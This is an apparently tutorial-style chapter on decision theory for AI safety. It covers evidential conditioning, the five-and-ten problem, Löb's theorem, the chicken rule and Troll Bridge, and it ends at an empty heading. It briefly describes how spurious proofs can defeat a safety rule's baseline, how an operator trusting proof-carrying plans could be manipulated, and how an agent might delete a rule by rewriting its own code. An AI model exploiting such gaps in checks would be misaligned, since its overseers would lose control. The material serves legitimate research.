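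P(crash | right) = (0.9 × 10⁻⁶) / 10⁻⁶ = 0.9

The expected cost is therefore 5 + 0.9 × 100 = 95 for turning right and 10 for turning left. The car concludes that turning right is dangerous, and it never turns right while it is working properly.

Changing how common the fault is does not help. At one in a billion, the numerator and denominator both shrink a thousandfold, so the answer is still 0.9. The result depends on what causes the right turns, and here the only cause is damage. More data of the same kind would confirm the figure, since nine in ten of the cars that turned right did crash. The figure of 0.9 is a correct forecast for cars seen turning right. But if an engineer made this car turn right, the probability of damage would stay at one in a million, and the expected cost would be 5.00009.

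Soares and Fallenstein describe a similar agent, which takes the best act only when cosmic rays hit it. Conditional on taking that act, it would pay a significant sum to be reset, because it would believe that the rays had compromised it. They attribute the error to spurious correlations. The conditional distribution reflects what could cause the agent to take the act, and those causes are irrelevant to what the act would achieve.

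Undamaged cars turn right too rarely. If they did so more than 17 times in a million, faults would cause fewer than one right turn in 18, and the expected cost of turning right would fall below 10. Deliberate exploration is one way to produce such turns.

Suppose the right turn leads to a lay-by, and a safety rule uses stopping there as the default act. Counting only crash damage, the baseline is 90 units, so if the rule tolerates 2 units more than the baseline, it allows any act with expected damage of up to 92. On the winding road in the previous section, the rule failed because inaction really was dangerous. Here it is just as useless, even though the lay-by is safe and the car's statistics are accurate.

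### More evidence from a longer default

Many safety objectives compare an act with a long period of inaction. This makes the problem worse under the evidential rule, because each idle step is further evidence.

Everitt and colleagues found two ways to extend the rule to a series of decisions. An agent can condition on its next act only, or on its whole future policy. In their example, an agent may carry a parasite that makes its hosts want to pet kittens. The probability of infection is 50%. The agent loses 10 units if it has the illness and leaves it untreated, or 4 units if it sees a doctor, who can cure it. An agent that conditions on its next act expects to lose 5 units by staying at home, so it sees the doctor. An agent that conditions on its policy treats the fact that it would refuse to pet any kitten it met later as evidence that it is healthy. Its probability of infection falls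 below 40%, so it expects to lose less than 4 units by staying at home, and it does so. The causal rule has only one extension, because intervening on future acts gives no evidence about the present.

The same thing can happen to the yard robot from the first section, which waits on 80% of stormy days and 20% of calm ones, if its controller decides afresh each hour. The odds of a storm start at 1 to 4, and conditioning on each hour of waiting multiplies them by 4. A planner that conditions on three idle hours therefore puts the probability of a storm at 16/17 and the expected damage at 9.4 units. If it treats the waiting as an intervention instead, the expected damage is 2 units however long the robot waits.

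Someone who can predict the agent can also choose what evidence it gets. In a problem that Soares and Fallenstein call evidential blackmail, a trading agent believes there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the agent perfectly. The researcher sends a message asking for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. The message explains all this. An evidential agent reasons that there is no scandal if it pays and there is one if it refuses, so it pays.

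But paying does not prevent a scandal. An agent that pays gets the message 99.6% of the time and has an expected loss of $100.2 million, while an agent that refuses gets it only when there is a scandal and has an expected loss of $0.6 million. If refusing were the default act in a safety rule, the message alone would raise the baseline from $0.6 million to $150 million.

### Probabilities for one's own acts

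Some philosophers would reject this whole approach because they deny the agent any probability for its own act. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) restates his 1977 principle that a model of a decision should exclude such probabilities. On this view, an agent forms an intention from its beliefs and desires. It may then come to believe that it will do what it intends, but by then it is too late to use that belief in making the decision. Levi defends the same principle with the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction".

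A planner that assigns no probability P(a) to its own act still needs a baseline from another source (see the first section). Spohn adds that the act has no causes in such a planner's model, because describing a cause's influence would require a probability for the act given that cause. In the robot's case, leaving out these causes removes the link from the controller to the act, as intervention does.

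A common argument for the ban is about betting. If somebody offers the robot a prize for waiting, the prize gives it a reason to wait, so the odds it accepts reflect how much it wants to wait rather than how likely it thought waiting was. If a probability is just a disposition to bet, the robot has none for its own acts. The philosopher James Joyce replied to Levi in 2002 that this argument relies on a flawed account of how to measure belief. Similarly, a thermometer that heats the water measures its temperature badly, but the water still has a temperature. Hájek also rejects the betting argument. Joyce went further and held that an agent needs beliefs about its own decisions for its deliberation to lead to action, though he agreed that these beliefs don't help justify the choice.

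Joyce does not want to use these probabilities to rank acts either, so the disagreement is narrower than the slogan suggests. For a machine, whether it has such probabilities is partly a matter of engineering. A model trained on a robot's logs will predict the robot's acts along with everything else in the logs, so a designer who accepts Spohn's principle has to remove those predictions.

Spohn has since qualified the principle. In a puzzle he uses, a scientist will pay a person $10,000 if a brain scan shows by midnight that the person intends to drink a toxin the next day that causes a few hours of sickness. Drinking the toxin cannot affect the scan, which is already over, but an early decision to drink affects both the scan result and whether the person drinks. Spohn therefore adds the decision to the model as a variable with its own effects. He uses the same approach to argue that even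 a causal decision theorist should take only one box in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor has filled the boxes in advance. An AI system whose operators read its plans before it acts is in a similar position, because the plan has effects even if the act never happens.

### Trembles in game theory

Game theorists face the same 0/0 when they ask what would follow a move that nobody makes. Suppose a firm is considering entering a market, and the firm already there threatens a price war. If the newcomer stays out, it gets 0 and the incumbent gets 2. If it enters, each gets 1 in peace and −1 in a price war. The threat keeps the newcomer out, so the incumbent never has to carry it out and loses nothing by making it. Each firm is doing the best it can given the other's strategy, yet if the newcomer did enter, the incumbent would do better not to fight.

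Reinhard Selten's 1975 solution supposes that players sometimes make mistakes, called trembles. If the newcomer enters by accident with probability ε, a policy of fighting gives the incumbent an expected payoff 2ε lower than a policy of peace. That is a loss for any ε above zero, so the incumbent gives up the threat and the newcomer enters. In 1982 David Kreps and Robert Wilson applied the same idea to beliefs. They calculated beliefs while every move still had a positive probability, then took the limit as the trembles shrank to zero.

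The limit depends on how the trembles are related to the facts. Suppose that the robot waits by mistake with probability ε on calm days and rε on stormy ones. Since storms come on one day in five,

P(storm | wait) = 0.2rε / (0.2rε + 0.8ε) = r / (r + 4)

The ε cancels, as the rarity of cosmic rays did, and r is left. With delivery at its original 5 units of damage and a limit of 2 units, the choice of r decides whether the robot may go:

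| Stray waits | Probability of a storm, given a wait | Expected damage from waiting | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely in any weather (r = 1) | 0.2 | 2 | Forbidden |
| Four times as likely in a storm (r = 4) | 0.5 | 5 | Allowed |
| Only in a storm | 1 | 10 | Allowed |

In a standard game, a player who has not seen the weather cannot tremble more often in a storm, so r is 1 and the result is the same as under intervention. But a player with private information may tremble differently depending on what it knows, so the method permits a wide range of beliefs about what an unexpected move reveals. The robot fits neither case because its controller receives the air pressure reading but its planner does not.

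### Embedded Bayesian agents

Meulemans and colleagues make the agent's predictions of itself part of the theory. Their embedded Bayesian agent predicts its own acts as well as its percepts, which are the observations and rewards it receives. Each of its hypotheses is a "universe", a probability distribution over both. The agent gives every universe λ a weight w and revises the weights after each percept and also after each of its own acts:

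w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) · λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h)

Here h is the history so far and ρ is the weighted average of all the universes. A universe gains weight if it gave the act a higher probability than the average did. This is how waiting raised the probability of a storm in the first section. The agent predicts the effects of each possible act using the weights it would have after taking that act, then picks the act with the best predicted effects. This is the evidential rule of Everitt and colleagues, applied to the next act.

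The main attraction is that similar agents can cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues consider two identical agents that repeatedly play a game in which each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. The agents care only about the current round and do not know that they are identical. Suppose each starts with a 10% belief that the other is a copy. Both defect at first, but each round in which they act alike is evidence that they are copies. Both switch permanently to cooperation once the chance that an independently chosen policy would have defected for that long falls below about 11%. An agent that treated the other's move as independent of its own would keep defecting.

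The "grain of truth" condition requires the agent's mixture of universes to give enough weight to the real one, which includes the agent itself. The agent's predictions then converge to the truth along the history that actually occurs. The "grain of uncertainty" condition requires every history and act to have positive probability, which avoids the 0/0 that comes from conditioning on an act with probability zero. Meulemans and colleagues note that including one universe in which everything happens at random is enough to meet this condition.

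That is an easy way to meet the condition, but it gives poor counterfactuals. If the robot only ever waits in the random universe, then conditioning on a wait puts all the probability on that universe, and the robot will expect the consequences of waiting to be random too. If the possible percepts are "no damage" and "10 units of damage", it will predict an average of 5 units in any weather.

The convergence theorem does not prevent this, because it covers only what happens. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, as Meulemans and colleagues define it, each agent's policy is the best one according to its own beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict the histories that the agents' policies produce. Beliefs about unplayed acts may still be wrong, so the definition allows spurious counterfactuals like the one in the first section. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, in their general setting,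 any set of deterministic policies can be an equilibrium of this kind if the agents have suitable beliefs. The same is true of agents that do not model themselves, so self-prediction is not the source of the problem. However, it adds another way to form the wrong belief, through what an act seems to reveal about the agent.

### Impossible acts and other universes

In the limit, an agent may become certain of its own policy, and the 0/0 comes back. Meulemans and colleagues deal with it by what they call a conditional completion. They take a sequence of models that give every act some probability and that approach the agent's actual model, and they use the limit of the conditional probabilities. One way to build the sequence is to mix the true universe ν with a second distribution q:

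p = (1 − ε)ν + εq

If ν gives the act a positive probability, the conditional probability approaches ν(e | a) as ε goes to zero. If ν gives the act zero probability, only the q term gives it positive probability, so ε cancels and the conditional probability is q(e | a). An agent that considers such an act infers that it is in a different universe from the one it believed in, and uses q to predict what that universe is like.

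The choice of q can change an agent's best action, as in a game between identical twins played once with the payoffs above. Suppose both twins are certain to cooperate. If the vanishing probability goes to both defecting, a twin that considers defecting expects the other to defect too. It would get 1 instead of 2, so it cooperates. If the vanishing probability goes to one twin defecting alone, a twin that considers defecting expects to get 3, so cooperation is no longer its best choice. The two models make identical predictions about what will happen. In one version of their theory, Meulemans and colleagues let nature or a designer supply q to express how the agents are related.

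For a safety objective, this is usually the wrong value. The robot's rule depends on how much damage there would be in this yard, on this day, if the robot waited. A conditional completion instead describes the yards and days in which a robot would wait. If q comes from robots that wait only before storms, the baseline is 10 and the rule permits too much. If q comes from robots that wait in covered depots, where storms do no harm, the baseline is 0 and the rule is too strict.

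The evidential figure is useful to an operator who sees the robot stop for the first time. The operator has good reason to check for a storm or a fault, and can use the conditional probability to judge how worried to be. The evidential figure may also be the appropriate one when the world contains copies of the agent whose acts vary with its own, though causal decision theorists would dispute that.

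A designer can also choose q so that waiting is independent of the weather, which makes the baseline 2, the same as under intervention. But to choose that q, the designer must already know that waiting does not cause storms and have decided to ignore the controller's influence on the act.

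## The five-and-ten problem in agents that reason by proof

A conditional probability is undefined when the agent is certain it won't take the act, but a logical implication always has a truth value. An agent that knows its own code could therefore search for proofs of statements such as "if this program returns 'wait', the damage is 2 units", then compare the numbers and choose. It could do this even if it were certain what it would do. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent of this kind makes no logical mistake and still takes the worse act.

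The agent can take either a $5 note or a $10 note, and it wants only money. Any observer can see that it should take the $10.

### From a forum puzzle to a formal problem

*5-and-10*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the forum where the problem took shape, gives an informal version. The agent supposes that it takes the $5. It knows that it always takes the larger sum, so on this supposition $5 must be more than $10, and it takes the $5. The agent is clearly wrong to keep its belief in its own good judgement and revise its belief about the money, when it should do the reverse. People can also reach odd conclusions when they imagine taking the $5, such as Demski and Garrabrant's example, "I'd have to be blind". But they still see that the $5 is the worse option, and take the $10.

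The formal version contains no such mistake. It grew out of attempts to model an agent as a program that reasons about its own output. *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* (Fallenstein, 2013) links back to a comment under *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a 2009 post in which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an agent should choose as if it controlled the result of the computation it runs. In 2010 Vladimir Slepnev, who posts as cousin_it, turned a related idea into a definite algorithm in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*. His agent and its world are both deterministic programs, and the agent can read the code of both. It looks for proofs, up to a maximum length, of statements of the form "if agent() returns a, then world() returns u", and then takes the act with the largest u it has found. Slepnev hoped that results like this might one day make separate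 theories of counterfactuals unnecessary.

He also explained why the agent can trust the largest number. Suppose it proved that taking the $5 brings $1,000. It would take the $5 and get $5, so the proof system would have proved something false about a short computation, which a consistent system cannot do. This argument does not cover statements about acts the agent rejects, because the agent never makes the "if" parts of those statements true. The first commenter on the post described a world where act 1 would bring 1,000 and act 2 would bring 5, and a module that gives 99% probability to "act 1 brings 1" and to "act 2 brings 5". The agent takes act 2, and both statements turn out to be true, the first only because the agent never takes act 1.

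The commenter did not expect the same trouble with proofs. Two years later cousin_it (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, built an example with proofs and credited Benja Fallenstein with being the first to raise the problem. (UDT is updateless decision theory, which inspired the 2010 algorithm.)

### The agent and universe programs

Demski and Garrabrant use two short programs. In the version below, the arrow means "if … then", and x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.

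```
A():
    search a long list of possible proofs
    if one proves "(A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)"
            with x greater than y:
        return 5
    otherwise:
        return 10

U():
    if A() = 10, return 10
    if A() = 5, return 5
```

A() is the agent and U() is the universe, which pays out whatever note the agent takes. Each program can refer to the other's code, and A() can refer to its own, using a standard technique called quining. The agent looks sensible because it takes the $5 only if it has a proof that the $5 is worth more, and otherwise takes the $10.

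### Provability and Löb's theorem

The agent needs a formal system for writing its proofs. Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, with rules for addition, multiplication and induction. Programs and proofs are strings of symbols, which can be encoded as numbers, so PA can also express facts about programs and proofs. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) distinguishes the claim that a PA proof of P exists, which we make from outside PA, and the sentence □P, which expresses the same claim inside arithmetic. A PA proof can use □P as a step.

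One might expect PA to prove □P → P, "if P is provable, then P", for every sentence P. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that it does so only for sentences it can prove anyway:

If PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

For example, let P be "0 = 1". PA cannot prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" unless it can prove that 0 = 1. That conditional amounts to the claim that PA is consistent, so this case of the theorem is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

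The proof of Löb's theorem uses a self-referential sentence S, constructed by Gödel's methods so that PA proves S equivalent to □S → P. Suppose S has a proof. Then PA proves □S → P. It also proves □S, because it can check the proof of S, and so it proves P. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □S → □P. We assumed that PA proves □P → P, so it also proves □S → P. This is equivalent to S, so PA proves S. It therefore proves □S, and from □S and □S → P it proves P.

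### Why the agent takes the $5

Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes 5 it gets 5, and if it takes 10 it gets 0":

(A() = 5 → U() = 5) and (A() = 10 → U() = 0)

The argument then runs as follows.

1. Suppose that P has a proof, and that the agent searches long enough to reach it.
2. P has the form the agent is looking for, with x = 5 and y = 0, so the agent returns 5. If it comes across another suitable proof first, it returns 5 anyway.
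3. The universe then returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent does not return 10. The second half of P has a false "if" part, so it is true as well.
5. So if P is provable, P is true. This reasoning only follows the code of the two programs, and PA can reproduce it. PA therefore proves □P → P.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
7. The agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

Step 4 relies on material implication, the classical "if" from the first section, which is true whenever its "if" part is false. PA can prove both "if it takes 10 it gets 0" and "if it takes 10 it gets 10" without contradiction, since together they imply only that the agent does not take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call the agent's proof spurious, although every line of it is valid and its conclusion is true. The agent goes wrong when it uses this conclusion to predict what would happen if it took the $10.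 Thinking for longer does not help, because the agent has no false belief to correct.

*Decision Theory* (abramdemski and Garrabrant, 2018) is the forum version of this material. In the comments, Ian Televan objected that nothing has gone wrong, because the program is not meant to maximise money. It is meant to return 5 if it finds a certain kind of proof, and it does so. Demski replied that a design should do well at its task, and that this one looks reasonable to a programmer who has never heard of spurious proofs. He added that something like it "was seriously proposed at some point".

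### The default branch and the order of search

The agent takes the $5 because a proof triggers that branch, not because $5 is the smaller sum. If the programmer swapped the branches, so that a proof in favour of the $10 triggered taking the $10 and the $5 was the default, the same reasoning would make the agent take the $10.

Two other commenters, Jozdien and Eigil Rischel, asked why the original agent cannot prove the mirror image of P, "if it takes 10 it gets 10, and if it takes 5 it gets 0". Proving the mirror image would not be enough to make the agent take the $10, because it takes the $10 only if it finds no proof in favour of the $5. If PA proved both sentences, the agent would take neither note, and PA would be inconsistent. To rule this out, PA would have to prove its own consistency, which it cannot do. The mirror image therefore does not satisfy the first half of Löb's theorem.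 Rischel reached much the same explanation during the exchange.

A fairer design has no default. It looks for any proof that gives a value for each note, then takes the note with the higher value. Its choice depends on which proof it finds first. Demski remarks that people who build theorem provers usually treat search order as a matter of speed, since the same theorems can be found in any order. For this agent, the order can also change which statements about its own action are true.

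Searching short proofs first works with the universe above, because a direct proof that the $10 brings $10 takes only a few lines. One supposes that A() returns 10 and reads the result off the code. But this search order may fail if the universe runs a long calculation before it pays out the 10, as in cousin_it's example. The direct proof may then have to follow the whole calculation. The spurious proof uses only the fact that the agent does not take the 10, so it can leave out the calculation and stay about as short as before. If the long calculation ended in 0 instead of 10, the agent might take the right note because of a spurious proof, so a good result would not show that its reasoning was sound.

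Demski and Garrabrant state that the shortest proof will be spurious when the universe is hard enough to predict, but they do not prove it. The seven steps do not directly apply to an agent that searches in order of length, because in step 2 it might find a different proof before it reaches P, and take the $10. One reader of cousin_it's post, gRR, tried several times to construct a universe in which such an agent provably fails, and cousin_it found gaps in several of the attempts. Searching short proofs first is not guaranteed to work, but the argument that it fails is less complete than the argument against the agent with a default.

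The example that cousin_it did prove uses a biased search. A separate program, Q, gives the agent a proof, which the agent checks before acting on it. Act 1 yields 5 and any other act yields 10. Q looks only for a proof that act 1 yields 5 and every other act yields at most 5. If such a proof exists, Q supplies it, the agent takes act 1, and the statement is true, so by Löb's theorem the proof exists. The agent's check doesn't help, because the proof is valid. Vladimir Nesov commented that Q differs from an ordinary search only in ignoring natural proofs, and that an agent which trusts such a source can be argued into anything. An operator who approves any plan that comes with a machine-checked proof that it beats the alternative would be in the same position if the proof could refer to the planner's own choice.

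### A safety rule with a fallback

Fallenstein's note compares three kinds of agent. A maximizer needs a value for every act, so it is vulnerable to spurious proofs. A satisficer looks for a proof that some act reaches a fixed target, such as at least $7, and takes that act. It is safe from this problem because its proof concerns only the act it takes. If it proved that the $5 brings at least $7, it would take the $5 and refute its own proof system. A meliorizer has a fallback act and departs from it only if it can prove that another act is better. Even with the $10 as its fallback, it can take the $5 because of a spurious proof.

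The delivery robot's safety rule has the structure of a meliorizer, with waiting as the fallback. Suppose the robot has to prove that delivering stays within the limit of 2 extra units before it may move. Let D() be the expected damage, which is really 5 for delivering and 2 for waiting. Now take the sentence

(A() = deliver → D() = 5) and (A() = wait → D() = 10)

If this statement is provable, the robot delivers. The damage is then 5 and the robot has not waited, so both halves of the statement are true. By Löb's theorem, the statement therefore has a valid proof, and the robot crosses the lawn.

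The figure of 10 here has nothing to do with storms. Any figure of 3 or more would satisfy the rule, and the argument would work even if waiting did no damage. Requiring a proof before the robot leaves its default therefore makes the problem worse, because the robot then takes the riskier action when it finds a proof. A fixed limit, such as "deliver only if the damage is provably at most 4 units", would avoid the problem as a satisficer does. But the rule would no longer compare delivering with waiting, so it would forbid a delivery that does 5 units of damage even on a day when waiting would do 10.

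### Searches that have to stop

Löb's theorem concerns proofs of any length, but a real program stops searching at some point, so the proof of P might be too long for it to find. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) addresses this with a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length.

Write □ₙP for "P has a proof of at most n characters". Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, such as the limit on a program's search. The theorem is:

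If PA proves that □_f(k) p(k) → p(k) for every k, then there is a threshold k̂ such that PA proves p(k) for every k above k̂.

The theorem applies to PA and to other systems that can represent computable functions, provided they write numbers compactly, as in binary, and allow abbreviations. The function f, which sets the permitted proof length, must be computable and grow fast enough. A single general proof covers all values of k, so its length is fixed, and applying it to a particular k adds roughly as many characters as k has digits. A limit of a million characters takes only 20 binary digits to write. The argument also uses proofs that other proofs exist, which are longer than the originals. Critch bounds this expansion with a function E and requires f(k) to outgrow E(c · log k) for every constant c. He expects E to be roughly proportional to length in practical theorem provers, in which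 case f(k) = k easily grows fast enough.

Critch's theorem applies directly to the five-and-ten problem, though he does not discuss it. Let Aₖ be the agent with its search limited to proofs of k characters, and let p(k) be the sentence P with Aₖ in place of A. If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, Aₖ finds a suitable proof and returns 5, which makes p(k) true. PA can prove that this holds for every k, so by Critch's theorem p(k) is provable for every k above some threshold. If Aₖ took the $10, the payoff would be $10 and p(k) would be false, so above the threshold the agent must take the $5. An agent whose limit is too small to find any suitable proof takes the $10 by default, so raising the limit can make its choice worse.

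Critch's own application is a program called FairBot, which plays a one-round game and cooperates if it can prove within its limit that its opponent will cooperate. Two copies of FairBot cooperate once the limit is large enough, although it might seem that they would wait for each other until time ran out. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two copies would do, and all of them got it wrong at first or gave an invalid argument. Levine reports that Duclaux and colleagues have since checked this kind of cooperation by computer, using the proof language Lean 4.

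No one yet knows how large the limit must be. Levine lists as an open problem how much longer the proof of P can be than the proof of □P → P, and says that a good bound would turn the argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget". He also notes that Critch's growth condition still has to be established inside a specific proof system. The objection about finite searches therefore has some practical force. Trying every possible proof in turn takes time that grows exponentially with proof length, as cousin_it notes about Q, so a simple program that does this might never reach the spurious proof. But a designer who relied on this would be depending on the agent to be bad at finding proofs.

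Being unsure about the situation doesn't reliably protect the agent either. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still go through the usual proof for the case in which it does.

### Logical "if" and counterfactual "if"

Some critics attribute the five-and-ten problem to using the wrong kind of conditional. "If it takes the $10, it gets $0" is true as a material implication but false as a counterfactual, and the agent needs the counterfactual to evaluate taking the $10. On this view, the problem is a flaw in one narrow type of design, and most other ways of handling counterfactuals would not have it.

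The diagnosis is correct, and the problem is easy to fix in the case of the two notes. The agent can ignore what it knows about its own code, treat A() as a blank, and work out what U() returns with 5 or 10 filled in. This in effect puts the agent back outside its model, like the engineer with a two-row table, and Demski agrees that it solves the puzzle.

However, someone then has to specify where the blanks are. A() appears by name in U(), but another universe might also contain a second program that is written differently and always gives the same output, like the depot's copy of the robot's planner. Filling in A() alone would leave the second program unchanged. Slepnev's 2010 agent can discover the connection by proving that the two outputs are equal, which it can do only because it reasons about its own code. This ability made the logical "if" attractive, and a replacement has to find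 such connections another way or do without them.

If the objection is right that the fault lies in the logical "if", then even flawless deduction from a complete description of the agent and its world does not determine the value of the act not taken. Slepnev hoped to get this value without a separate theory of counterfactuals. The chicken rule, under which an agent immediately takes any act that it proves it will not take, is meant to keep the logical "if" by preventing the agent from proving its choice too early. Replacing proof with probabilities does not fully solve the problem either, since agents that learn probabilities for logical sentences have a five-and-ten problem of their own.

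Televan considered how he would choose between two acts and found that he was "selectively blind" to the fact that he would never take the worse one. Demski thought that many people share this intuition, but replied that the difficulty is specifying the blindness so that an agent with it reliably chooses well.

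## Repairs to proof-based agents and the Troll Bridge problem

Two repairs let a proof-based agent take the $10 in the five-and-ten problem while still using the logical "if". The chicken rule stops PA from proving that the agent will reject an act, and best-first search makes such a proof harmless. But with either repair, the agent in the Troll Bridge problem refuses to cross a bridge that would have held.

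### The chicken rule

Vladimir Nesov worked out the rule in April 2011, and Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, built an agent around it. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that can answer whether a statement has a proof, so the agent needs no limit on its search. It follows three steps:

1. If PA proves that the agent will not take some act, take that act at once.
2. Otherwise, for each act, find a value u such that PA proves "if the agent takes this act, the universe returns u".
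3. Take the act with the highest value.

If PA proved that the agent will not take the $10, step 1 would make the agent take it, so PA would have proved something false. No such proof exists if PA is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements. For the act that the agent checks first, PA only needs to be consistent, because it could also prove from the code of step 1 that the agent does take the act, which would be a contradiction. For acts checked later, the same reasoning may show only that PA proves its own inconsistency, which a consistent but unsound system can do. Slepnev first wrote that the system would be inconsistent, then changed this to "unsound" after a reader's correction.

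In the five-and-ten problem, PA can prove from the universe's code that the $5 note brings $5 and the $10 note brings $10. If PA also proved that the $10 note brings nothing, the two claims about that note would imply that the agent does not take it. Step 1 would then make the agent take it and get $10. A proof of the spurious claim would therefore make the claim false, rather than true as in the original agent, so Löb's theorem no longer applies. The agent finds one value for each note and takes the $10, whatever order it searches in.

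Slepnev's optimality result is relative to the formal system. If the system proves that some act is best, the agent takes it. This requires a sound system, a halting oracle and a provable value for every act. If an act has no provable value, step 2 fails, and Slepnev tells the agent to "break down and cry". He adds in the comments that this often happens in games between players who are not in identical positions.

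The chicken rule would also remove the delivery robot's spurious baseline. PA can prove directly that waiting does 2 units of damage. A proof that waiting does 10 would therefore imply that the robot does not wait, and the chicken rule would then make it wait. But the chicken rule applies to every act on the list, including those the safety rule is meant to prevent. If a bug in the proof system let the robot prove that it would never cross the lawn, the chicken rule would make it cross.

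*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) examines whether a milder remedy is enough. Its agent has a halting oracle and, for each act, a list of possible payoffs in a fixed order. For each act, the agent records the first payoff on the list that PA proves the act would yield, then takes the act with the highest recorded payoff. If PA proves that the agent won't take an act, every payoff is provable for that act, so the agent records the first one on the list.

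If the list for the $5 note starts with 5 and the list for the $10 note starts with 0, the agent takes the $5. If both lists start with 10, it takes the $10. Benson-Tilsen proves that, for agents of this type, only one search order guarantees the best result in every universe. Each list must start with the highest possible payoff, or with infinity if there is no highest. The agent then assigns that top value to any act that PA rules out, which has the same effect as the chicken rule. The proof assumes that the payoff depends only on the act and that PA can prove what payoff the chosen act brings.

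He is not satisfied with the remedy, because the agent deliberately sabotages its knowledge of itself and might delete the rule if it could rewrite its own code. Nesov had a related reservation. He first thought the rule solved a long-standing problem about counterfactuals, then noticed that replacing the agent with an equivalent program that the formal system cannot analyse would have much the same effect.

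### Searching for the best outcome first

Updateless decision theory, or UDT, evaluates an act by asking what would follow if the agent's algorithm selected it, wherever that algorithm runs. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, give a version based on proofs:

```
for each outcome, from best to worst:
    for each available act:
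        if PA proves "A() = act → E() = outcome":
            return act
return the first act on the list
```

E() is the environment. When choosing between the two notes, the agent starts by looking for an act that provably yields $10. Suppose it checks the $5 note first. If it found a proof that taking this note yields $10, it would take the note and get $5, so PA would have proved a falsehood. It finds no such proof, moves on to the $10 note, and takes it.

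If the agent checks the $10 note first, it takes that note immediately. PA can then prove that the agent does not take the $5 note, and therefore that the $5 note brings $10. This second proof is spurious but harmless, because the agent already has the best outcome. In general, if PA proves that the agent will not take an act, it also proves that the act brings the best outcome. PA can prove that the agent will not take an act only if the agent gets the best outcome from some other act. Otherwise every proof the agent finds is genuine, and it gets the best outcome that PA can prove for any act.

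Modal UDT is the same algorithm in provability logic, where □ means "PA proves that" and formulas describe both the agent and its universe. It has a stronger optimality theorem, which covers problems where the payoff provably depends only on the agent's action, not on how the agent chose it. For every such problem, adding certain true axioms to PA lets modal UDT achieve the best result any agent could get. These axioms may simply state what each action leads to, so the theorem shows that the agent uses correct information well, but not that it can obtain that information.

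The algorithm can't run as written, since it needs a halting oracle. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want a definition of the best act, not a practical program. A more serious limit is that in many environments there are no proofs to find, because the environment involves chance or contains other agents searching for proofs about this agent. The guarantee also covers only an agent that evaluates its own acts. An auditor who used the same search on another program could still conclude that the program's best output is one it never produces.

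Being able to prove more can be a disadvantage. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game, due to Slepnev, in which a human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their number in dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing. The human expects the agent to predict any choice the human makes, and so writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1.

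### A bridge guarded by a troll

In *Troll Bridge*, Demski describes a problem on which both repairs fail, and credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge or wade through a stream. A troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a bad reason, here meaning that the agent's logic is inconsistent.

```
U():
    if A() = cross and PA is inconsistent, return -10
    if A() = cross, return 10
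    otherwise, return 0
```

The agent takes the act with the highest provable payoff, and wades if it can prove nothing. PA is in fact consistent, as almost all mathematicians believe, so crossing would bring 10. But the agent can prove that crossing brings −10:

1. Suppose PA proves that crossing brings −10, and suppose the agent crosses anyway.
2. The agent crosses only if it has proved that crossing brings at least as much as wading. So PA must also prove that crossing brings 10, or that it brings 0.
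3. Two different payoffs for crossing imply that the agent does not cross. But it does cross, and PA can confirm this from the code, so PA is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. So if PA proves that crossing brings −10, then crossing does bring −10. PA can reproduce this argument, and by Löb's theorem it proves that crossing brings −10.
6. PA also proves that wading brings 0, so the agent wades.

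Critics reject step 2 as a way of working out what would happen because it reasons back from the act to what must have produced it. The self-driving car in an earlier section made a similar inference when it treated a right turn as evidence of damage from a cosmic ray. *Troll Bridge* also compares this reasoning to evidential decision theory, since both methods add the act to what the agent knows and then derive what follows.

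One reader objected that the proof depends on what the agent does by default. Demski replied that this dependence would be worrying, and that the argument still works for a different default if the troll is adapted to it.

Wading is defensible for this agent. It acts only on proofs, and PA cannot prove its own consistency, so the agent can never prove that the bridge is safe. But its certainty that the bridge would have exploded seems wrong. If a safety rule used crossing as the default act, the baseline would be −10 instead of the true value of 10, and the rule would allow almost anything.

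In a probabilistic version of the problem, the agent's choice itself looks wrong. Under the chicken rule, this agent crosses if it assigns probability zero to crossing, and wades if it assigns probability zero to wading. Otherwise it takes the act with the higher expected payoff, and wades if there is a tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. If the agent can prove that crossing brings −10, it prefers to wade, so it could only be crossing because of the chicken rule, and the bridge would explode. By Löb's theorem, the agent therefore proves that crossing brings −10, and it wades.

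An agent that weighed the risk would cross whenever it thought an explosion less than 50% likely, since the gain and the loss are equal. This agent wades even if it would lose only 0.000001 in an explosion, because it gives the explosion a probability of 1. Even after crossing safely for a long time, an agent based on a logical inductor (an algorithm that learns probabilities for logical sentences) may find the proof and stop, according to *Troll Bridge*.

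### Is it a mistake to refuse?

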